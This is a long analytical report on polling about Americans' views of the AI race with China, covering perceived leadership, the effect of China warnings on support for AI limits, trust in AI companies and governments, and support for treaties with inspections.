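| Subject of the question | Which country is more advanced in developing AI | Which country leads in AI capability and innovation |
| United States | 12% | 51% |
| China | 36% | 24% |
| About equal | 18% | No share reported |
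| Not sure or don't know | 33% | 25% |

El Economista's *México cree que China está liderando la carrera de la IA* (2026) gives dates for Public First that are at most eight weeks apart, a short time for the share who think the United States is ahead to fall by 39 points.

The answer options explain part of the gap. Public First's three shares add up to 100%, leaving no share for people who thought the countries were level. If Pew had not offered that answer and all 18% who chose it had picked the United States instead, Pew's figure would have been 30%. If only 25% had also been unsure, as in Public First's survey, and the 8% no longer unsure had picked the United States too, the figure would have been 38%, still 13 points below Public First's.

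The answer options can't explain any of the 12-point gap between Pew, where 36% said China was ahead, and Public First, where 24% did. People who thought China was ahead had no reason to change their answer if the "equal" option was missing, so leaving it out would have kept Pew's figure the same or raised it.

The samples might differ, but Pew's subgroup results suggest that this matters little. An online panel could easily contain too many men or chatbot users, and both groups are more confident than average about the United States. But only 18% of men, 17% of Republicans and 16% of chatbot users told Pew that the United States was more advanced, so a sample made up entirely of any one of these groups would still give a figure more than 30 points below 51%.

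That leaves the wording and the preceding questions. The phrase "more advanced than China" has respondents compare the United States with a rival whose progress has been in the news for years. A question about who leads in innovation may instead make them think of ChatGPT and the famous American companies, though this is a guess.

Other surveys are closer to Pew's. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 12% said the United States was moving ahead of other countries, and a larger share said it was falling behind. Years earlier, researchers asked Americans to compare either American or Chinese AI research, assigned at random, with that of other industrialised countries. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that 46% of those asked about American research rated it above average or best in the world, as did 52% of those asked about Chinese research. Public First's 51% is therefore the outlier,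 though a third of Pew's respondents had no view. Because the polls disagree, no single one is reliable evidence that the public wants to race because it thinks America is behind, or that it accepts caution because it thinks America is ahead.

### What a warning about China does

If people answer from whatever comes to mind, a pollster should be able to change their answers by giving them something new to think about. In 2024, America's New Majority Project asked people to choose between policies that limit rapid AI development and policies that allow it, then asked again after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader.

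| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit AI development | 66% | 50% | −16 |
| Develop AI as quickly as possible | 19% | 33% | +14 |
| Neither answer | 15% | 17% | +2 |

After a single argument, about a quarter of the people who wanted limits stopped supporting them (at least 16 of 66 points), which is a large effect for a survey question. Limits still won by 17 points, and the sponsor says that rapid development remains a minority position.

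The design probably exaggerates the change. The same people answered before and after hearing a one-sided warning, and many probably noticed which way the pollster expected them to move. No control group answered twice without the warning, and nobody heard a counterargument, such as the risk that a hurried American company loses control of its own system. Opinions that change within minutes during a survey may also change back by the following week.

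In March 2026, Napolitan News Service asked about strict rules that "might allow" China to lead and found the same split, with 33% favoring speed and 43% favoring rules. The match is partly coincidence, since the questions differ, but both polls mentioned a Chinese lead and found about a third of respondents against regulation.

*Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports a survey that used a fairer procedure. Respondents read a briefing on each proposal and arguments for and against it. Experts from both sides of the debate had checked that the briefings were accurate and that the arguments were the strongest ones in use. Majorities found the arguments against regulation convincing, yet larger majorities still supported government certification. So people can be persuaded that caution hurts innovation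 without wanting less caution. Of these surveys, this one comes closest to an actual public debate, though it tested arguments about innovation more than arguments about losing to China.

### The arms-race experiment

Randomly assigning the arguments removes most of these doubts. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who published their results in 2019 as researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), told all their respondents that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. They then divided people at random into a control group, which read nothing more, and three groups that each read a short news article:

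- The nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- The risk article argued that an arms race could increase the chance of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The common humanity article gave the same warning about war, and quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

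Everyone then rated their agreement with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. This is one of the few studies whose questions mention a downside of racing as well as a downside of caution.

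On average, people weakly agreed with both statements. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so agreement with one statement barely predicted agreement or disagreement with the other. This could mean that many respondents had no real opinion, a pattern Converse described in earlier surveys. But it could equally reflect a considered position, because a country can build up its military AI and negotiate at the same time, as the United States did with nuclear weapons.

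The nationalist article and the one with Hawking's quote had no clear effect on agreement with either statement. The risk article lowered agreement with military investment by 27%. This seems to be a fall relative to the average rating, not 27 percentage points. People who read the risk article also agreed more with cooperation than with investment, while the other groups agreed with the two about equally.

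The message that leaders actually use had no measurable effect, which counts against the idea that they can talk the public into a race. But the study is limited evidence. The control group had already read that an arms race was under way, so the nationalist article may have added little that was new. The study asked about military investment, which is narrower than the pace of AI development, and it predates ChatGPT. It also measured the effect of three articles on responses to two statements, which gave six chances of a significant result. If none of the articles had any effect and the six tests were independent, at least one test would still look significant at the usual 5% level about 26% of the time. Hawking's article carried the same warning about war as Musk's but had no measurable effect, which makes it more plausible that the result for Musk's article was due to chance.

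Politicians often argue that the United States could lose to China on AI, but no experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how this argument affects Americans' views on AI safety by showing it to a random half of participants. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI has not yet divided voters along party lines, but it was about AI's effects on jobs and the economy. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment on safety and innovation did not name a rival.

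### Random samples, volunteers and sponsors

The type of panel matters less than the wording of the question. The probability panels and YouGov's volunteers gave nearly the same answers on whether AI is moving too fast, apart from YouGov's 71% in May. When questions set safety against speed or a lack of rules, Gallup's nationally representative sample favored safety by 80% to 9%, and the AI Policy Institute's volunteers did so by 78% to 8%. Balara reports a split of about 80% to 20% among voters Fox News drew at random from a voter file. The minority in the Fox poll is larger mainly because its published shares leave almost nobody undecided.

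This agreement doesn't prove that the volunteers resemble everyone else, since the questions weren't identical and two errors can cancel out. In 2023 the institute also paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions with the same wording, and says the results matched closely. But YouGov also relies on volunteers, so any bias that volunteers share would have appeared in both sets of results. The institute's survey and the University of Maryland's are not completely independent either, because Cint supplied respondents to both.

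The two kinds of sample disagree most about young people. Among the institute's volunteers, 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those over 65. In AP-NORC's probability panel, people under 30 were more worried about AI's pace than people over 60, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The questions differ, and a person can be excited about AI and still think it is developing too fast. But young adults are hard to recruit and some volunteers click through surveys carelessly, so one online poll is not enough to establish what young Americans think of AI.

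Polls sponsored by groups with very different interests, such as the AI Policy Institute and Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, have found similar support for rules. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of artists and musicians whose work AI threatens. The poll found that more people supported guardrails than believed American leadership in technology is important.

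Sponsors have more influence over which considerations respondents hear. The AI Policy Institute mentioned bioweapons, and America's New Majority Project mentioned the Chinese Communist Party. Both also chose what to put first in their summaries. The project's summary opens with the 43% who see Chinese leadership in AI as a greater safety risk than rapid American development, and ends with the 50% who still want limits.

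### Which results hold

The table gives the lowest and highest results for each claim and the most likely reason for the difference.

| Claim about Americans | Range | What seems to move it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 63% to 71% | Date, panel or wording |
| American leadership is at least somewhat important | 72% to 79% | Answer scale |
| Rules or limits preferred to speed or light regulation | Lead of 10 to 71 points | Whether the question mentions a Chinese lead |
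| Powerful systems need outside testing or review | 59% to 89% | Whether respondents read the critics' case |
| AI development should stop for a time | 21% to 63% | What else is on offer |
| No new data centre in the community | 38% to 72% | A regulated or neutral alternative |
| The United States is ahead of China | 12% to 51% | Probably wording |

The first two claims hold across every design that tests them. The direction of the third also holds, because the cautious answer was the most common with random samples and volunteers, with sponsors on both sides, and after a one-sided warning about China. The size of the third depends on the wording: eight in ten want safety rules when the tradeoff is slower development or China is mentioned briefly, but between four and five in ten do when pollsters dwell on China taking the lead.

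The cue-following view is therefore partly right about the United States. Most people hold their answers loosely enough that a paragraph of text can shift the total by about 15 points. But no poll covered here has found a majority for the fastest development, even though several of the sponsors would have welcomed one.

A few much-quoted results each come from a single question. Only the 2024 America's New Majority Project poll measured the same people before and after a warning about China, and only Zhang and Dafoe tested a warning about an arms race on a random group. Change Research's April 2026 survey found that a majority would accept stricter rules even if China might take the lead. This is the finding closest to the dispute between Washington and its critics, but Swartz does not give the size of the majority. Napolitan News Service asked a similar question a month earlier and found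 43%, more than chose the alternative but less than half.

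## Whom people trust to control AI

Large majorities of Americans want safety rules for AI, but people disagree about who should write and enforce them. Whom people trust also affects how fast they want AI to develop. An American who distrusts AI companies has a reason to want them restrained, but if she distrusts the Chinese government even more, she has a reason to want those companies to hurry. If she distrusts her own government, she may doubt that a safety law would achieve anything.

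A survey about "trust in AI" may not measure trust in AI's makers, the respondent's own government or the rival government, because it asks only about the technology. Trust in the technology also depends on the task. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 American citizens in spring 2026 and found that 47% trusted AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information, but only 23% trusted it that much to make ethical decisions.

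### American views of AI companies

In Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. Another 24% had some or a lot of trust, including 3% who had a lot.

Americans trust technical experts at AI companies more than they trust chief executives to tell the truth about generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text or images). The public relations company Edelman surveyed 1,000 adults online in each of five countries in October 2025. According to Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), 43% of Americans trusted scientists and technical experts at companies that help develop AI to tell the truth about the technology, while 27% trusted chief executives to do so.

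Americans trust the wider technology industry even more. Edelman's *Trust and the Crisis of Grievance* (2025) reports that 63% trusted it to do what is right, down from 73% in 2015. So Quinnipiac's 74% probably reflects, in part, what people think of a few famous executives.

Americans are also suspicious of the companies' motives. In a May 2026 poll, CBS News (2026) found that 78% thought AI companies were promoting AI to give themselves more power, and the same share thought they wanted to replace human workers. But 71% thought the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% must have thought they were seeking both power and these advances.

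This distrust supports the caution view, but people who feel it can still want their country to lead. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 69% said competition with China was important, so at least 43% of Americans held that view and also distrusted AI company leaders. They want their country to compete through companies whose leaders they don't trust, and they could reasonably see safety rules as a way to make that tolerable.

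### Whom Americans would put in charge

Fox News asked registered voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI. Balara reports that 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. The three government options drew 61% combined, so the industry came first only because the question listed them separately.

Still, more than a quarter would leave oversight to the industry, which is surprising. Women and younger voters leaned towards this answer. In the same poll, women and voters under 30 were also more likely than others to want a careful approach, so some people who want AI to slow down evidently don't want politicians to slow it.

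In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, 39% of Americans said they could trust neither party to do a good job of handling AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans more. Labow also reports that 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI.

These figures count against the cue-following view, because about four in ten Americans don't trust any party on AI. Executives such as Altman and Amodei could give cues instead, but three quarters of the public distrust the leaders of AI companies. Distrusted leaders can still influence opinion by pushing people the other way, and some Democrats may favor caution partly because Trump opposes a slowdown. That wouldn't explain why most Republicans also favor safety rules.

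In the May CBS News poll of 2,064 adults, 67% thought the federal government would not enact policies to ensure appropriate use of AI, and 20% were certain it would not. Republicans were split, while most Democrats and independents doubted it would.

Some of this doubt depends on who is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. Overall confidence among voters hardly moved. In 2023, under Biden, Fox News found 39% of voters confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, and in January 2026, under Trump, it found 36%, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

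People can distrust the government and still want it to regulate AI. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. The independent safety standards Quinnipiac asked about were more popular than the government-led standards in the AI Policy Institute's June survey. This may be because people distrust both companies and politicians, but the institute's respondents also read an argument for letting companies lead.

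### Trust in the rival

Few surveys measure whether people trust the rival government on AI. Pew Research Center (2025) came closest, asking people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI. These answers do not show which policy people want, because someone who distrusts Beijing to regulate AI might want America to race or might want an agreement with inspections.

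Trust in companies is indirect evidence of whom people would trust to control AI. Edelman's *Trust Amid Insularity* (2026), a survey of 28 countries from October and November 2025, found that 60% of Americans trusted global companies based in the United States, compared with an average of 44% for companies based in 14 other countries. The 44% average includes companies from friendly countries, so the gap between Americans' trust in American companies and in Chinese companies is probably wider than 16 points. In China, 90% trusted Chinese companies and 73%, on average, trusted foreign ones.

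People who distrust American AI companies when a pollster asks only about those companies may still prefer them to Chinese ones. This may partly explain why a warning about China reduced support for limits on AI in the 2024 America's New Majority Project poll.

### What Chinese respondents say about AI and its makers

Trust in AI is far higher in China than in the United States. In Edelman's October 2025 survey, 87% of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans. Edelman also found that 54% of Chinese respondents embraced the growing use of AI and 10% rejected it, while 17% of Americans embraced it and 49% rejected it.

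Embracing AI meant calling oneself enthusiastic or passionate about its growing use. Since 87% of Chinese respondents trusted AI but only 54% embraced it, at least 33% trusted it without embracing it. Most of those who did not embrace AI chose the middle answer, "comfortable", which does not amount to a demand for faster development.

The American figure looks sound, because YouGov (2026) found in February that 35% of Americans trusted AI at least a fair amount. The Chinese figure is harder to check and seems to depend more on the question. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a 47-country study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, found that 68% of respondents in China were willing to trust AI, compared with 41% in the United States. That 27-point gap is half the size of Edelman's.

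Neither study reports how much Chinese people trust Chinese AI companies. Edelman asked about AI companies and AI separately in late 2024 but gives only the averages for 28 countries, which were 56% trust in AI companies and 49% in AI. In Edelman's October 2025 survey, 83% of Chinese respondents trusted chief executives to tell the truth about generative AI, and 87% trusted scientists and technical experts at companies that help develop it.

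These figures are weak evidence of strong support for the industry, because Chinese respondents reported about the same trust in AI scientists as in online influencers. Edelman asked about 11 groups in China, and trust ranged only from 80% for the heads of nonprofits to 88% for friends and family, with influencers at 84%. Americans' trust in the same groups ranged from 27% for chief executives and influencers to 71% for friends and family.

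Chinese respondents were more critical when they had to choose which of two statements was more likely. In China, 61% said business leaders would be honest with employees about jobs lost to generative AI and 39% said they would not, compared with 30% and 70% in the United States. This 31-point gap between the countries is smaller than the 56-point gap on trust in chief executives, though the questions cover different subjects.

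There is less evidence about trust in the Chinese government to control AI. Edelman found that 24% of American respondents trusted government leaders to tell the truth about generative AI and 25% trusted regulators to do so, but it did not ask either question in China. The company says it avoids questions that might cause respondents or itself to break local laws.

The Melbourne and KPMG study offers a partial substitute. In China, 69% called current safeguards sufficient, but only 49% were aware of any AI regulations or policies in their country, so at least 20% thought the safeguards sufficient without knowing of any regulations or policies. They may have been thinking of protections built in by companies, but it seems just as likely that they were generally confident that someone was in control. People in China also expected an independent regulator and the industry to share the work of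 controlling AI with the government.

### Useful services and economic growth

One explanation for the gap is that people in China have benefited more from AI and economic growth. Semafor's *China’s trust of AI is higher than the US’* (2025) attributes the enthusiasm to AI being entrenched in Chinese life, starting in childhood. Melbourne and KPMG found that 82% of respondents in China had experienced or observed benefits from AI, compared with 61% in the United States. Half of the Chinese respondents had also experienced or observed negative outcomes, so trust in China persists despite some bad experiences.

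People who find AI helpful tend to trust it more. In the four other countries in Edelman's survey, trust in AI was 36 to 45 points higher among people whom generative AI had helped to understand complex ideas than among those who had noticed no effect. But people who already trust AI probably use it more and judge it more generously, which would explain part of the difference.

Comparing the five countries gives another test. The figures come from two Edelman surveys done within about a month of each other in late 2025.

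| Country | Trust AI | Average trust in business, government, media and NGOs | Employees who use AI at work weekly or more | Expect the next generation to be better off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 87% | 80% | 60% | 56% |
| Brazil | 67% | 56% | 61% | 30% |
| Germany | 39% | 44% | 38% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 44% | 37% | 14% |
| United States | 32% | 47% | 37% | 21% |

Brazilian and Chinese employees use AI equally often, but trust in AI is 20 points lower in Brazil, so frequent use can't be the whole explanation. It may still matter, because Brazilians trust AI more than they trust their institutions, while people in the three countries where employees use AI less trust their institutions more than AI. Five countries are too few to say how much each factor contributes.

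Economic optimism explains Chinese respondents' trust less well. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share who expected the next generation to be better off fell from 69% to 56%. Over the same year, trust in the Chinese government rose by three points, trust in business rose by two, and trust in AI rose from 72% (Westcott 2025, *The AI Trust Imperative*) to 87%. The two AI figures come from different questionnaires, so the size of the rise is uncertain, but there is no sign of the fall one would expect if trust depended on economic optimism. People may instead be basing their trust on decades of rising incomes, which a single bad year would not undo.

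### Trust in AI or trust in general

The other explanation is that people in China report more trust in nearly everything. Edelman's late-2024 survey is the best test of this because one questionnaire covered AI, business and government. Some of the figures below were calculated by taking Edelman's results from a year later and subtracting the changes it published with them.

| Late 2024 | China | United States | Gap in points |
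|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 72% | 32% | 40 |
| Business | 81% | 55% | 26 |
| Government | 83% | 41% | 42 |
| Average of business, government, media and NGOs | 77% | 47% | 30 |

Trust in AI was 40 points higher in China than in the United States, and average trust in institutions was 30 points higher. If trust in AI rises point for point with trust in institutions, three quarters of the gap in trust in AI reflects general trust in institutions rather than attitudes specific to AI. By the same reasoning, the difference in trust in government alone would account for the whole gap, and the difference in trust in business alone would account for all but 14 points.

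Chinese respondents also trusted AI less than they trusted business or government. Relative to their other answers, they were slightly wary of it. Americans were much warier and trusted AI less than they trusted any of the four institutions, including their government.

The results had changed somewhat by late 2025, when Chinese trust in AI (87%) was about level with trust in government (86%) and slightly above trust in business (83%). The United States and China then differed by 55 points in trust in AI and by 33 points in average trust in institutions, or 60% as much. But the AI figures came from the October survey, which was entirely about AI and may have prompted more favorable answers in China.

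Edelman's way of counting trust may exaggerate the differences between countries. It counts respondents as trusting if they pick one of the top four points on a nine-point scale. If answers were normally distributed with a standard deviation of two points, moving the average from 5 to 6 would raise the share who "trust" from about 40% to about 60%. If people in one country habitually answer one point higher, they will appear far more trusting of everything the survey asks about.

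Chinese respondents may also overstate their trust in the government. List experiments suggest they do so by roughly 25 points. Subtracting that would lower the late-2025 figure to 61%, still well above the 39% of Americans who trusted their government.

Much of the Chinese public's trust in AI therefore seems to be trust in whoever is in charge. This fits the idea that people in China are relaxed about AI because they expect the state to control it. They might accept a slowdown ordered by the government as readily as they accept the current pace. A US president who ordered either would do so without most Americans trusting him on AI.

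## Whether people would support an international agreement

Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, and most would also be concerned if China took the lead. An agreement that slowed both countries could address both concerns. Support would depend on its terms and on whether people expected China to comply. Pollsters have asked Americans about treaties and about China's trustworthiness, but rarely in the same question.

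### Four proposals

Politicians and pollsters often run together four proposals that would have quite different effects.

| Proposal | What the United States does | What China does | What a supporter has to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral slowdown | Slows down | Whatever it likes | China may gain ground |
| Reciprocal slowdown | Slows down while China does | Slows down while the United States does | China may cheat |
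| Treaty with inspection | Accepts legal limits and foreign inspectors | Accepts the same | Inspectors see American sites and may miss Chinese ones |
| Joint project | Builds advanced AI with other countries | Joins or stays outside | Partners share the technology and control over it |

Polling on one proposal is a poor guide to support for the others because each has different drawbacks. A voter who thinks American AI companies are dangerous whatever China does might want them to slow down alone but object to foreign inspectors in American data centres. Another voter might oppose slowing down alone but support a treaty. A joint project would not necessarily slow AI development.

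The usual objection to slowing down, that China would win, is strongest when only one country slows, because it concerns the gap between the two. Suppose, for illustration, that American AI is 10 points ahead on some scale of ability and gains 20 points a year, while Chinese AI gains 15. If neither country slows, the American lead grows to 20 points in two years. If only the United States halves its speed, it gains 10 points a year to China's 15 and loses its lead in two years. If both halve their speed, the American lead still grows to 15 points in two years.

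If both countries agreed to slow down and China secretly returned to full speed, the American lead would shrink by 5 points a year. If inspectors discovered this after six months, the United States could speed up again after losing 2.5 points. So someone who doesn't trust China can still support a treaty with inspections if they think inspectors would catch cheating early enough.

Reciprocity is less attractive to Americans who think China is already ahead. With the same speeds but a Chinese lead of 10 points, the United States would catch up in two years at full speed and four at half speed. In Pew's June 2026 survey, three times as many Americans thought China was ahead as thought the United States was.

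### Questions that leave China out

The polls that show Americans want AI to slow down mostly concern the United States alone. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, prints the wording of five national polls. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% chose to slow down or stop in response to a question about AI companies "in the U.S." CBS News asked what "U.S. A.I. companies" should do about the speed of research and development, and 43% said slow down, 12% stop, 37% keep the current pace and 7% speed up. Among Republicans, 41% wanted a slowdown or a stop. Neither question mentioned what Chinese companies would be doing.

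Survey questions about superhuman AI also don't specify whether Congress would restrict American companies alone or governments would act together by treaty, so respondents had to guess. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* describes a YouGov survey of 1,118 people for the AI Policy Institute, in which 63% wanted regulation to prevent superintelligent AI altogether. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, and 8% disagreed. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports 64% support for an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe.

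Support for a reciprocal slowdown should be at least roughly as high as support for a unilateral one, because the United States gives up less if China slows down too. The exception is people who object to any foreign say over American companies, who might support only a unilateral slowdown. Any respondents who assumed that other countries would slow down too make support for acting alone look larger than it is.

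The September 2026 Politico poll, which found the public split, is a more reliable guide because it mentioned the risk of falling behind. Goddard reports that 63% of the respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. A slowdown by both countries would matter most to people who take the danger seriously but are unwilling to risk losing the lead. Politico's published result doesn't show how many of them would change their answer if China slowed down too.

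### Treaties and shared standards

The largest majorities for an international agreement on AI are in *Common Ground 2026* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. In its national survey of 2,509 adults in February 2026, 77% wanted the United States to work with other nations on "an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs", including 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans. Slightly more people (79%) supported a treaty to ban weapons that can fire without a direct human command.

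The program then surveyed 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts between 27 May and 25 June 2026. Support for the AI treaty ranged from 70% to 84% across these places, and the lowest support among Republicans in any of them was 63%.

As in the Program for Public Consultation's earlier surveys, respondents read a briefing before they answered. The 2024 briefing, in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes AI programs that broke regulations, gave incorrect information or treated some groups unfairly, and people who used AI to spread misinformation and fake videos. Reading about these problems probably makes people more willing to regulate AI.

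A much smaller majority, 55% to 26%, supported shared safety standards in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll. The institute compared the standards to international agreements on nuclear technology and aviation safety. The argument it gave in favor was that coordinating with allies would make the standards more effective. The argument against was that foreign governments would gain influence over American companies and progress would slow "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions".

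That description leaves China out of the agreement, so the question measures support for friendly countries restraining themselves while their rival does not. This is closer to a unilateral slowdown than a reciprocal one. A majority still said yes, though support among Republicans (49%) and Democrats (55%) was the lowest of the 15 measures on which the AI Policy Institute compares the parties.

Support for these standards was lower than support for the Maryland treaty by 27 points among Democrats and 29 points among Republicans. If the arguments about China and foreign influence caused the gap, they affected both parties about equally. But the gap could also have other causes, since Maryland surveyed adults while the institute surveyed likely voters, and people may prefer treaties to shared standards.

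In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide whether and how companies develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations came first, ahead of national regulators. Technology companies came fourth overall, but first among the people who knew least about what AI can already do. The support for international scientific organisations is a good sign for a treaty, but it doesn't mean people would accept these organisations' decisions if China ignored them. In the same survey, 60% called competing with other countries a good reason to develop AI that matches human experts.

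Pollsters have had little time to ask about the dialogue on AI that the United States and China announced in late September 2026. Three of the polls that Hendrix lists were conducted around or after the announcement, by Quinnipiac (24–27 September), AP-NORC (24–28 September), and the *Economist* and YouGov (2–5 October). The questions he quotes are about the pace of AI, and none mentions an agreement. In the October poll, 71% of registered voters said AI was advancing too quickly, so voters might support an agreement to slow it down, but nobody seems to have asked them.

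### Working with allies or building AI together

Gallup's 2025 survey asked how the United States should develop its AI technology, and 42% preferred a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries. This does not necessarily show support for international cooperation on safety, although it is sometimes read that way, because a coalition can race against China as easily as it can restrain itself. Vigers and Lall also report that 58% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans chose the broad coalition.

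RAND came closer to asking about a joint project. In spring 2025 it asked its panel whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). The options included the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership and a multinational partnership. A multinational partnership could resemble a "CERN for AI", a proposed research organisation that member countries would fund together, as European countries fund the particle physics laboratory CERN.

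The most common single answer was "none of the above". More than half of the people who chose another option picked one of the two partnerships. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could also mean that a person distrusts everyone on the list, which would be a bad sign for public support of any international body.

Sargent and colleagues then estimated how each attitude related to people's choices, holding the other attitudes, age, sex and income constant. For each extra point a person gave to the importance of monitoring AI on a scale of 0 to 10, the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" were about 1.23 times as high (e^0.208), so five extra points would nearly triple them. For each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI, the odds of choosing the US government were about 1.14 times as high (e^0.135),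 so five extra points would roughly double them. Concern about China had no clear effect on choosing a multinational partnership.

Fear of China therefore seems to increase support for American institutions without turning people strongly against international ones. But the survey did not specify which countries the partnership would include, and many respondents probably pictured allies.

People weakly favored cooperation in GovAI's 2019 arms-race experiment, one of the few studies to name China as the partner. The statement they rated gave two examples of cooperation, joint work between American and Chinese AI laboratories and common safety standards, so someone who agreed may have wanted only one of them. Respondents also doubted that cooperation would happen. On average, they gave it a 48% chance on making AI systems follow human values, the highest of the five issues, and a 40% chance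 on preventing surveillance that violates privacy.

A joint project that includes China is probably the least popular of the four proposals, because people who want to limit sharing AI technology with China are unlikely to want to build AI with it. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 64% supported limits on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries, and 16% opposed them. The question included the objection that such limits could hurt American companies.

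### Whether Americans expect China to comply

The best evidence of doubt comes from a May 2024 poll that asked 2,000 registered voters how much they trusted the Chinese Communist Party to keep its side of any future international agreement to limit AI. America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) gives the full results.

| Group | A great deal of trust | Some trust | No trust | Don't know |
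|---|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 4% | 14% | 74% | 9% |
| Democrats | 6% | 18% | 66% | 9% |
| Independents | 3% | 12% | 74% | 12% |
| Republicans | 3% | 10% | 82% | 5% |
| Generation Z | 16% | 33% | 30% | 20% |
| Baby boomers and older | 1% | 6% | 89% | 5% |

Voters' trust that China would comply with an agreement varied far more by age than by party. About half of Generation Z had at least some trust, compared with 7% of baby boomers and older people. Only about 300 respondents were under 30, so the Generation Z figures could be off by six points or more, but sampling error can't explain a gap this large.

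The 74% probably overstates how many people have no trust at all. The scale had no option for a little trust, so people who felt that way had to choose between "somewhat" and "none". The question also named the Communist Party instead of China, which invites a harsher answer. In the published slides, it comes after one with a warning that slowing AI in the United States could make China the world leader. If voters answered in that order, many already had the rivalry in mind.

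In the slides, the compliance question also comes before the project asked again whether people wanted limits on AI development. The 16-point fall in support for limits could therefore be partly due to thoughts of Chinese cheating, as well as to the warning about Chinese leadership. The fall is the closest these polls come to measuring how distrust affects support for caution, but the two causes can't be separated.

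Many voters would accept restraint on American companies even though they did not trust China to honour an agreement. At the end, 50% still wanted limits and 74% had no trust in Chinese compliance, so at least 24% of voters, about half of those who still wanted limits, must have held both views.

Americans have also come to see Chinese companies and the Chinese state as one thing. American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, surveyed 1,000 people in May 2026 about doing business with China. Given two statements, 70% of respondents, including 64% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans, chose the one saying that the Communist Party controls both private companies and the military. Someone who believes this has reason to suspect Chinese AI companies of secret military work, but also to think that Beijing could make its companies obey a treaty if it wanted to.

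None of these polls measures how much inspections would increase support for an agreement. In an earlier survey, the Maryland researchers asked about an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and 77% were in favor, the same share that favored a treaty in 2026. If the two questions are comparable, a body with inspectors is about as popular as a treaty in general. But neither question mentioned that China might cheat, which is when inspections should matter.

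A pollster could easily test whether inspections affect support for an agreement with China to slow AI. The pollster would ask one random half of a sample about the agreement alone, and the other half about the same agreement with inspectors in both countries. With 1,000 people in each half, the margin of error for the difference would be about 4.4 points. Inspections might also turn some supporters against the agreement, because foreign officials would visit American sites.

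Pollsters would have to specify in the question what the inspectors could do, and treaties often leave that open. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an AI treaty proposal on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons left the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA. Respondents who support "a treaty with inspections" are therefore approving terms that negotiators have yet to write.

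### The comparison with nuclear arms control

Americans faced a similar choice in the early 1980s, when polls regularly found large majorities for a nuclear freeze that would also bind the Soviet Union, though most Americans distrusted the Soviet government. In 1987 President Ronald Reagan, who often quoted the Russian proverb "trust, but verify", signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which let each side inspect the other's missile sites. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5.

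This history suggests that the 74% with no trust in Chinese compliance do not necessarily oppose an agreement. People may want inspectors because they think a rival will cheat if it can. But the freeze polls differed in wording, and none can be used to estimate what share of Americans would back an AI treaty. By the 1980s, Americans had also lived with nuclear weapons for decades and knew what a nuclear war would mean, whereas their opinions on AI can shift by 15 points in a single survey.

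AI systems are also harder to inspect than missiles. Missiles are large and each side can count them, but a data centre that trains a dangerous AI system may look much like any other, and a finished system is a file that people can copy. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) explains that IAEA inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting civilian nuclear material to military use. It argues that the nuclear governance model would not suit AI because the technologies are so different.

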